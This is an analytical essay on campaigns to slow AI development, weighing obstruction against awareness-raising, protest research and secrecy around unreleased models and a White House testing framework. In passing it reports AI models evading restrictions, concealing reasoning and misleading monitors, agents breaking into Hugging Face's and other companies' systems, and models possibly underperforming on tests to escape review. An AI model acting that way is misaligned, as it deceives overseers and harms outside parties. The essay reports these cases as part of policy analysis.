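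The plan could also fail or backfire. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could lead to authoritarian government, raise the risk of war and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. They also acknowledge that campaigners can't credibly lead workers against automation after helping to speed it up. One group would have to accelerate automation while another organised the backlash, without the public finding out. This would be hard to keep secret because the strategy has been published in a journal.

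Sterri and Skjelbred argue that AI should replace many workers before it threatens humanity, because investors will pay for more capable models only if earlier ones make money. This expectation was reasonable when AI companies depended on sales to fund each new model, but it is less reasonable now that investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars in advance and AI models do much of the research inside the companies. Dangerous capabilities could arrive while most offices are still adapting to the previous generation of models.

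Workers may also demand limits on the use of AI rather than on its development. In the Ipsos survey, almost three-quarters of Americans wanted government action to prevent job losses from AI, but a government can do that by restricting how employers use AI, without slowing frontier research. Sterri and Skjelbred regard a ban on use as a temporary victory, because investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end. Far more capable models would then enter the economy at once.

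Safety campaigners can avoid all these problems by working with unions without trying to change the pace of automation, and this work has already begun. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping people in charge of AI, has support from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and from the actors' union and a teachers' union. PauseAI, ControlAI, Christian groups and the Institute for Family Studies signed it too. Such a coalition has to start with a general statement, but its members can reach people who would never read a book about superintelligence.

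### Exaggeration, fatigue and party division

Campaigners have an incentive to overstate the danger, since alarming claims attract more attention. The petition in Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) seeks a million signatures and states that some of the most powerful AI systems under construction are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". No leading developer is known to design its models that way. Models have been documented sometimes evading restrictions without their developers intending it, which is arguably more worrying. WeMove Europe writes that the people building AI "have called for governments to slow the AI race down", but the July statement from AI workers asked only for the means to do so. Team Human describes the same statement accurately without weakening its case.

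Exaggeration does the most harm with officials and AI workers, who can check the claims. A legislator who repeats an exaggerated claim and has to retract it will be slower to trust the next campaigner. People who are told to expect a catastrophe by a certain year will also stop listening if the year passes without one.

Even accurate warnings may wear people out. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab compares AI to climate change as a subject "too terrifying to contemplate", and people who feel helpless may prefer to think about something else. In polls, concern about AI was as high in June 2026 as at the start of the year, so there is no clear sign of fatigue so far. A campaign can reduce the risk of fatigue by giving people something useful to do, such as writing to a representative about a particular bill.

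Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* instead criticizes experts for warning about AI before they had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety into political action. On this view, the attack on Altman's home was a foreseeable result. The criticism is persuasive about the order of events, but it is hard to build a coalition around a danger that nobody has described yet.

Party division is probably the greatest long-term threat to the campaigns. De Simone describes the partisan split over climate change in the United States as an outcome to avoid "at all costs". AI has largely avoided such a split so far. The Sanders–Casar proposal had the support of 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and the parties were two to six points apart on the main safety questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they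 agreed with neither party on AI policy. Pew interviewed 3,554 people (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*).

That leaves both parties free to take up the issue, but voters often adopt their party's position once it has one. Both sponsors of the best-known bill are on the left, and President Trump has taken the developers' side on data centres and global rules. If Republican voters follow him, a slowdown will need Democratic control of Congress and the White House, and the next president could undo it. President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the main achievements of safety advocates working inside government, lasted only until Trump took office.

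Campaigners who accept this risk often say that large movements take time. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly and defeated an industry deeply embedded in the economy. Yet 20 years passed between the founding of its main committee in 1787 and the law that banned the trade, and Britain took about three more decades to abolish slavery. AI campaigners start with majority support, which the abolitionists did not have, but on Kokotajlo's forecast they may have only months to turn that support into law.

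## Whether obstruction or awareness-raising achieves more

Because time may be so short, some people conclude that directly delaying a developer would gain time more reliably than persuading voters. Others think obstruction can never spread as far as a change of opinion can. The core of this second view is Grace's claim that broad condemnation of AI progress "will trickle into myriad decisions", including which jobs people take, what policies companies adopt and what laws countries pass.

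### The scaling argument

The full argument that awareness-raising scales better has six premises:

1. An act of obstruction removes one input, which the developer can replace.
2. Developers adapt, so the same act achieves less the next time.
3. Legal risk and the need for secrecy keep the number of participants low.
4. A changed belief affects many decisions.
5. People who change their minds persuade others.
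6. A widely shared belief can become law, which binds every developer.

A developer that is refused a building permit can usually find another site and loses a few weeks of progress at most. But governments can withhold an input from many developers at once. Export controls keep advanced chips from a whole country, and a cap on research compute would slow every developer it covered. Developers' ability to replace what they lose is therefore a serious problem for private opponents of AI but a much smaller one for governments.

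Developers adapt to obstruction. Some now build their own power plants to avoid fights over the grid, much as Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges within months. But they adapt to persuasion too. The industry finances friendly candidates, and a company accused of recklessness can publish a safety policy. The delay from obstruction ends once a developer finds another site, whereas voters who have changed their minds keep their new views until someone persuades them otherwise.

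Unlawful obstruction attracts few participants, because few people will risk jail and organisers of secret action can't advertise for volunteers. But hundreds of local groups are fighting data centres by lawful means, while PauseAI's demonstrations, which are also lawful, have often been tiny. People seem to join when a project affects their own town, and this may matter more to them than whether they are obstructing or persuading.

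How many decisions a changed belief affects depends on who holds it. Amodei's change of mind altered Anthropic's training schedule, staffing and internal rules within months. Voters' long-standing preference for slower AI has had far less effect. Grace noticed in 2022 that people were often convinced intellectually but had not changed their behaviour, and thought it would not be hard to help them organise. Experience since then suggests that organising them is harder than Grace expected.

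How much a campaign grows depends on how many others each new supporter persuades. Suppose a campaign persuades 100 people, and each of them persuades *R* others, who do the same. If *R* is 0.5, the total levels off at 200. If *R* is 1.2, it passes 3,000 after ten rounds and keeps growing. Nobody has measured *R* for warnings about AI, and it can change quickly. The number of groups opposing data centres rose quickly and then levelled off. This shows that obstruction can also recruit people, and that rapid growth may not last.

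More people can follow a norm than hold the belief behind it. Grace's examples include Victorian clothes, which many people find more attractive than modern ones but almost nobody wears, because it would look odd. Some people enforce rules about acceptable speech only because they fear criticism if they don't. If frontier AI work became shameful in the same way, researchers might avoid it without believing it was dangerous. But the norm would have to compete with the appeal of very well-paid jobs, and it would have less effect in countries where nobody shared it.

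The argument depends mostly on the sixth premise, because a law can turn majority opinion into a delay for every developer in a country. That premise is largely untested, since California's SB 27 and the Sanders–Casar proposal are still bills. Such measures can also be short-lived, like the Texas data-centre moratorium.

A law that slows AI is itself a form of obstruction. In the scaling argument, government obstruction that results from awareness-raising counts as an achievement of awareness-raising, and is compared with obstruction by people who have no official power. The comparison is uneven, but it fits the choice most people face, because someone who cannot refuse a permit or ban an export can usually achieve more by persuading officials who can.

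### Scarce researchers and scarce chips

Some things developers need are much harder to replace than a building site. People in AI safety have debated since at least 2022 whether this makes development more fragile than it looks. One side says that very few people can do frontier research, and that companies without them lag behind even when they have plenty of money. If many of those researchers left for ethical reasons, investors might also lose confidence. The other side says that thousands of capable people in neighbouring fields could retrain, and that rival companies would gladly hire anyone who left one developer but stayed in the field.

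Tadepalli's formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of how much a developer would slow down if it lost researchers. If a tenth of them left and everyone had contributed equally, software progress would continue at about 94% of its earlier speed. If that tenth had been doing half of the work, it would fall to about 68%, and the developer would lose almost four months of progress in a year. Losing researchers could therefore matter if talent is very unevenly spread, at least until the developer found replacements. It should matter less as AI models take over more of the research.

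Persuading researchers to quit might also leave development to colleagues who worry less about AI, since the most worried are the easiest to persuade. A researcher who comes to share these worries but stays may be able to strengthen a company's safeguards, though this can also become an excuse for continuing to build dangerous models.

The scarcity of researchers is a reason to persuade them. Nobody can withhold researchers from a developer the way a council can withhold land, and violence would be as wrong and self-defeating here as anywhere else. Awareness-raising may not need to reach millions of people, because a few thousand AI workers could slow frontier development considerably if enough of them agreed to.

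Chips are a more lasting bottleneck, because so few factories make them and even China's government has not been able to replace its foreign suppliers quickly. Governments can restrict the supply by law, and suppliers can decide whom to sell to, but nobody else can lawfully withhold chips on any significant scale, so an ordinary opponent of AI still has to persuade officials. The bottleneck makes success more valuable, because a few governments could slow developers almost everywhere by agreeing to limit the supply.

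### Governments that are only half alarmed

Awareness-raising can also make things worse. A warning about superintelligence contains two claims, that it would be enormously powerful and that nobody may be able to control it, and a government might believe only the first.

A government that has hardly thought about superintelligence may still slow AI somewhat because voters worry about jobs, privacy or their children's safety, and one that fully understands the danger has good reason to stop. Some supporters of a slowdown call the stage in between a "valley of doom". Officials at this stage understand how powerful AI could become, but they think the main danger is that a rival will build it first, so they try to build it faster. A campaign that moves officials from indifference to this stage and no further increases the risk.

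Some invented numbers show when the gamble is worthwhile. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50% with an indifferent government, 30% with one that is half alarmed and 80% with one that fully understands. If a campaign has a probability *q* of taking the government all the way, and otherwise leaves it in the valley, the campaign helps only if

0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.5,

which means that *q* must be above 40%.

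This assumes that the government would stay indifferent if campaigners kept quiet. If AI progress will alarm officials anyway, the right comparison is with the 30%, and any chance of getting out of the valley is worth taking. That seems closer to the situation in late 2026, because after the order against Fable 5 the government would be unlikely to become indifferent again even if campaigners went quiet.

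Concern for national security has led to both racing and restraint. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Both superpowers knew how destructive the bomb was, but neither trusted the other enough to reach an agreement, and an arms race followed. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, partly because each expected an unrestricted race to leave it less secure. Security officials can therefore support a slowdown, but only if they believe winning the race would endanger their own country too.

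An incident can push a government to slow AI development or to speed it up, depending on whom the government blames. If officials attribute an AI-assisted attack to criminals or to China, the obvious response is to build better AI for defence. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was harder to interpret that way, because no human directed the agents' individual steps. Campaigners who explain such an incident early and accurately may influence the response more than they would through months of ordinary campaigning.

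*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a joke forum post, argues that PauseAI and effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, are each helping the other's cause. The public turned against nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, even though nuclear power was statistically safer than fossil fuels. On the post's argument, accelerationists make a similar disaster with AI more likely by rushing, and such a disaster could slow development for decades. The post also repeats the complaint that safety advocates prevent useful warnings, and compares their work to fitting a car for rough ground so that it can drive "more smoothly off a cliff".

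The post ends with a disavowal of this reasoning and a warning that clever schemes in complex systems can do irreversible damage. The argument about accelerationists is still fairly convincing, and one commenter who recognised the joke agreed that accelerationists would do better to accept a slowdown now. The argument about pause advocates is weak, because a pause would delay the large failures as well as the small ones. Another commenter noted that all three accidents in the nuclear comparison involved civilian power, so they are poor evidence that a disaster would stop states from racing each other.

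### Whether disruption wins people over

Blockades and other disruptive protests obstruct so little that their value depends on how people react to them. Researchers have tested how people react to other movements' disruptive protests, and the results conflict.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about more or less extreme protests, for causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. The extreme protests included blocking highways and vandalising property. The total sample was 3,399, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Participants tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral, feel less emotional connection to the movement and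 identify with it less.

Sympathy for the cause did little to prevent a loss of support. Conservative participants became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Yet the same tactics are good at attracting attention and putting pressure on institutions. Activists may not expect to lose support. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they expected it to increase public support.

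A group that loses support may still help others in its movement. The radical flank effect is the change that a movement's more extreme members cause in support for its moderates. It could be positive, if moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the radicals do. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, the first about animal rights and the second about climate (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022).

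Each participant read about two groups. The first had either moderate or radical tactics, and either a moderate or a radical agenda. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood, and some activists advocated violence. In the climate experiment, activists damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group was always moderate, and every participant read the same description of it. Average support was as follows, with the two experiments using different scales:

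| Support for | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| First group, animal rights | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Moderate second group, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Moderate second group, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The moderates gained about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment, a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, the group with radical tactics lost about four times as many points as the moderates gained. A radical agenda did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment, and Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for the wider cause. They acknowledge that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. The results don't justify violence, because the benefit to moderates was slight even though the activists were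 invented and nobody was hurt.

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, which let researchers look for the effect outside an experiment. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used YouGov surveys of the same people before and after that week. An earlier account from Social Change Lab, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, reports that 1,741 people answered the first survey and 1,415 of them completed the second.

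Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group than Just Stop Oil, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the total increase of 0.06. Something else probably caused the rest, and the COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time.

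People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil were slightly less supportive of climate policies, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. There was also some sign of polarisation, with people who already disliked environmental groups becoming less supportive and sympathisers becoming more supportive.

The largest of these experiments found no radical flank effect, since moderate climate groups did not benefit from extreme actions. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and more extreme actions caused larger reductions. Because the sample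 was large and the researchers registered their plan in advance, this is good evidence against relying on radicals to help moderates.

Other studies suggest that disruptive protests reduce support for the protesters but not for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. They found that extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that disruptive tactics reduced their support for climate efforts and 13% said the tactics increased it. Yet reminding people of such protests in an experiment did not change their beliefs, so people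 may misjudge how protest affects them. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a German study, notes that the conflicting findings often come from different research methods.

### Attention and sympathy

Most of these studies measured what people thought of a group or policy shortly after hearing about a protest. They provide less evidence on whether protest makes an issue more important to people, which is where AI campaigns are weakest.

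*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) tracks press coverage of Just Stop Oil over three years. Newspapers mentioned the group far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. The number of articles about oil and gas licences, the subject of its main demand, rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a similar rise in coverage of the group. This sequence does not prove that the protests caused the increase, but both main parties had to take a public position on new licences.

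Much of the attention Just Stop Oil drew went to the protesters themselves. In a small survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. 16% of the public viewed it favourably. When coverage of the group peaked, coverage of oil and gas licences did not rise to match. Ministers also cited its protests to justify stricter protest laws. Berglund and colleagues find no clear sign that the group changed opinion on climate change or on licences. The Labour government later banned new licences, as the group had demanded, but nobody can tell whether it would have done so anyway.

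Votes provide a tougher test than surveys. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. To separate the protests' effect from other local differences, Wasow compared counties over time and used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but otherwise has little reason to affect how they vote. According to PoliSciData's summary, nonviolent protest was associated with a 1.6–2.5% increase in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties, while violence by protesters in 1968 probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and may have decided the election.

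Violence attracted more attention. A protest where both police and protesters were violent received almost three times as much coverage in The New York Times as a peaceful one, according to PRI (2020). But when the protesters were violent, the coverage shifted towards crime and order. Nonviolent protest won the most sympathy when police or mobs attacked the protesters. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying these results directly to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest.

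### How much of this applies to AI

Violence probably harms any movement's cause, so that result should carry over to AI. The evidence on peaceful disruption is harder to apply. Americans already favour slower AI but give it low priority, so a protest that made people think about AI more often could help even if they disliked the protesters. The risk is that news coverage would focus on who chained a door, and viewers would not learn what the protesters wanted from the government.

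A positive radical flank effect also requires people to tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab suspects it works best in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is clear. Many British people know Friends of the Earth, but few Americans could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, so someone who hears about a blockade may well blame everyone who wants to slow AI. Moderate groups can reduce this risk by publicly distancing themselves from the tactics. PauseAI, for example, forbids its members to break the law.

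If the effect did occur, AI companies might benefit most. A chief executive who proposes a 14-day waiting period looks very reasonable next to someone who demands a permanent ban and blocks an office. Protest could then benefit Amodei by increasing support for pacing, while setting the protesters back by making a pause less likely.

Researchers could test these possibilities for AI with existing methods. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI by having respondents rate three statements, including one about public campaigns, from 1 to 7. It measured support for bans on advanced AI with a similar scale. Researchers could describe a march to some people and a blockade to others, then compare their answers. They should also ask how important the issue is to each person, and ask again some weeks later, because a change that fades within days is unlikely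 to affect a vote.

### A certain delay or a small chance of a long one

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice between obstruction and awareness-raising depends on. Suppose that a group can afford one of two lawful projects:

- Obstruction would certainly delay one developer by 30 days. There is a 40% chance that this developer would otherwise have been the first to reach dangerous capabilities, and in that case its nearest rival is 15 days behind.
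- An awareness campaign would add two percentage points to the chance of a law or treaty that delays every developer by two years.

If the obstructed developer was in the lead, dangerous capabilities arrive only 15 days later, because the rival then gets there first. If it was not in the lead, nothing changes. The expected delay is 0.4 × 15 = 6 days. The campaign's expected delay is 0.02 × 730 = 14.6 days, so it comes out ahead as long as it adds at least 0.8 percentage points to the chance of the law. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

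| Assumption changed | Obstruction (days) | Awareness-raising (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14.6 |
| The developer is certain to be first, and its rivals are more than 30 days behind | 30 | 14.6 |
| The campaign adds only 0.5 points to the chance of the law | 6 | 3.7 |
| There is a 70% chance that the law comes too late to cause any delay | 6 | 4.4 |
| The campaign has a 3% chance of starting a race that brings dangerous AI forward by a year | 6 | 3.7 |
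| The obstruction angers people and takes one point off the chance of the law | −1.3 | 14.6 |

The second row assumes one clear leader, which is not how Amodei describes the American companies. The rows about late laws and races are more worrying for campaigners, because both seem quite possible. The experiments on protest matter so much because, as the last row shows, a tactic that gains a few days can easily do more harm than good if it makes a law even slightly less likely.

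Repeating the obstruction would delay frontier development further, but developers would adapt, which limits the added delay. If each attempt caused half as much delay as the one before, the total would never exceed 12 days. A government that held up every developer for 30 days would delay frontier development by the full 30 days with a single action, because no rival could use the time to overtake.

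Expected days are also a crude measure, because a small chance of a two-year delay can count the same as a certain fortnight. A fortnight might be enough to repair a known flaw in one model, but it would achieve almost nothing if alignment needs another year or two of research. In that case, the campaign's advantage is larger than the table shows. Grace warns against the opposite mistake of treating any temporary delay as worthless.

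The two percentage points, which represent what this campaign adds to the chance of a law passing, are the most important number and the hardest to estimate. Many laws would pass or fail whatever one group did. When incidents, AI workers and other campaigners also make a law more likely, a group that credits itself with the whole chance of it passing will greatly overestimate what it can achieve.

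## How each strategy affects secrecy

A campaign for a law depends on legislators knowing roughly what AI can do. Much of what alarmed people in 2026 became public because developers disclosed incidents they could have tried to hide. A strategy that leads developers to disclose less could therefore gain some time now but make later restraint harder to win.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Developers and governments hide different things, and each leaves outsiders with a different gap:

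- Unpublished research consists of methods and findings that a developer keeps to itself. Outsiders then can't estimate how soon more capable models will arrive, or check whether a safety method works.
- Undisclosed capabilities are things that an unreleased model can do and only its developer knows about. Anyone who tests the public models instead will underestimate the danger.
- Hidden facilities are data centres whose existence, owner or purpose is secret. They matter most to other governments, which want to know how much compute a rival has before they accept limits on their own.
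- Classified government work includes secret military projects and official tests with unpublished methods or results. Voters can't judge whether officials are controlling the danger or adding to it.

Some secrecy is useful. A developer should not publish the weights of a dangerous model, for example. But people trying to judthe risk rarely need the details that a thief or a rival would want. They usually need to know only that a model exists, roughly what it can do, and what went wrong when its developer tested it.

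### Withholding research to slow rivals

One of Grace's options for slowing AI is for developers to publish less research that helps their rivals. Suppose four developers each make three useful discoveries a year, all different. Each can use twelve discoveries if everyone publishes, but only its own three if nobody does. The real effect would be much smaller, because rivals often discover the same thing independently and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. A developer that is well ahead also has little to learn from the others, so withholding research may hardly delay the first dangerous model.

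In early 1939, before the Second World War began, the physicist Leo Szilárd asked colleagues in several countries not to publish experiments on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements that April. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg alerted the German military to the possibility of nuclear explosives. In 1940 American journals began sending sensitive papers to a committee, which held many of them back until after the war.

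One of the withheld results was that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. It is hard to say how much this delayed them, since their programme also lacked money and official support. Withholding results also drew attention to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Most of the American public knew nothing about the bomb until the United States used it on Hiroshima.

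Restraint in 1940 worked as well as it did because a small number of scientists controlled most of the important results and had a common enemy. AI developers compete with each other, so each has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a developer is keeping its methods secret out of caution or self-interest.

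Companies can also extend secrecy from their methods to research on AI's risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Two months later, Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for such AI, left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that he complained OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

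Both men had left or were leaving, and they may have remembered the worst cases. But if their accounts are right, such limits are hard to defend as a way of slowing AI, because research on what could go wrong usually helps rivals much less than research on how to build better models. If journals certified results but withheld the details, as Grace suggests, outsiders would still learn that the field had advanced, and a record of who found each result first would let researchers get credit later.

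### Models that stay inside the company

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that anyone can release them safely. The sources said some of these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes concealed their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

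Some staff would stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, perhaps with outside access through products for particular fields such as science and mathematics. Others would stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining.

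Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the model may still get out of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems ran on unreleased models.

A pause on releases also slows AI much less than a pause on development, because researchers can still use the new models. It widens the gap between a developer's best model and what the public knows about, while a pause on development narrows it. Suppose the capability of a developer's best model doubles every four months, and the developer normally releases each model two months after finishing it. Its internal model is then about 1.4 times as capable as its public one. If it stops releasing models for six months but continues to develop them, the internal model will be four times as capable as the public one by the end of the pause. If it stops development for six months but releases finished models on the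 usual schedule, the public model will match the internal one after two months.

In the first case, legislators and campaigners would be debating a model that was eight months out of date. They would still occasionally glimpse newer ones. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But companies choose which achievements to announce, and accidents happen irregularly. A developer that halts releases could keep the public better informed by publishing test results for its internal models.

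### The White House's unpublished framework

A government can learn about unreleased models without telling the public. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be for the order to cover it. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to covered models for up to 30 days before release.

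The framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said officials had no duty to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies will see the details, and it is unclear which "trusted partners" will get models early or whether they will include any foreign governments.

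Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to release its AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any decision. Smaller developers worried that the government might be giving the companies inside the process a head start. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

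The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents in August and sued for them on 1 September. In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, it argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, and to whom, without congressional oversight. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

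Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of withheld records: the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 46 pages of messages telling developers which partners could have early access to a model. In its letter of 30 October, the government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and that the draft order is privileged. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

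The case for classifying the tests is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. The case for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret is much weaker. Officials could explain, without revealing any tests, who makes the decision, what happens to a model that worries them and how a company can object. The public can't tell whether the reviews are a serious check or a formality, or whether they slow anything down.

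Outsiders have lost another source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that officials at CAISSI, as the centre now seems to be called, were informally reporting to a White House office. This raised concerns about the officials' independence, which are harder to settle if the centre's findings stay private.

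### Whether threats close companies and publicity opens them

One argument for awareness-raising is that it leaves the world better informed, while obstruction drives AI development into hiding. A developer that fears sabotage will guard its sites, tell fewer people its plans and become suspicious of visitors. Publicity gives insiders an audience and gives legislators a reason to require reports. The likely effects vary a good deal within each group of strategies:

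| Strategy | What developers or governments may hide | What outsiders may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Halting public releases | What the newest models can do | The company's stated reasons |
| A cap on research compute | Research under another label or at another company | How developers use their chips |
| Government testing | Criteria and results | Little, unless officials publish them |
| A treaty with inspections | Military sites and research on algorithms | Where chips are and what they are doing |
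| Sabotage by states | Facilities and progress | Very little |
| Opposition to data centres | The developer's name and plans | Sites, power demand and water use |
| Threats and violence | Where staff live and work | Very little |
| Public campaigns | Embarrassing incidents | Incidents and insiders' warnings |

The historical evidence that sabotage causes concealment is weaker than it first appears. Iran had started building its underground enrichment site before anyone discovered Stuxnet, probably because it expected an attack, so the threat alone may have been enough to prompt concealment.

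The violence of 2026 led AI companies to guard their buildings and executives more closely, but there is no clear sign that they disclosed less about their models. For example, OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face incident in July, three months after the attack on Altman's home. Sabotage by a foreign state would probably increase secrecy more, because it would threaten the models and data centres.

Opposition to data centres can make information about them public. A developer that needs a permit must disclose where it wants to build, and usually how much electricity and water it will use. Some developers have responded by applying through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names or asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. This hides who is behind a project for a while, but is hard to keep up once construction starts.

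The incidents of 2026 are fairly good evidence that one company's disclosure can lead others to disclose. After OpenAI reported what its agents had done, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. In August, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta had become the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A company that reports such an incident looks less unusual once others have done so. Still, each case had an outside victim who might have reported it first, and companies may be less forthcoming about failures that nobody else can see.

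Publicity can encourage concealment as well. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company *D* in lost business and public anger. Hiding it costs nothing unless somebody exposes it, which happens with probability *p* and costs *K*. Disclosure is the cheaper choice if

*D* < *pK*.

With *D* = 10 and *K* = 30, the company should disclose if the chance of exposure, *p*, is above one in three. If a campaign doubles the loss from disclosure to 20 and changes nothing else, the threshold rises to two in three. If the campaign also doubles the loss from exposure, the threshold returns to one in three. Campaigners can therefore encourage secrecy if they attack every company that admits a problem and ignore those that say nothing. They can encourage disclosure by persuading insiders to speak, which raises *p*, or by winning a law that punishes concealment, which raises *K*.

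### The dismissals at OpenAI

The chance of exposure depends heavily on whether employees feel free to talk to outsiders. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling information in an open letter a week later.

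ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

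Nobody outside OpenAI can say which account is right, because the company has not explained what the researchers did. A frontier developer needs strict rules on sensitive information, and a serious breach could justify dismissal even if the motive was good. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so OpenAI had not excluded outsiders completely.

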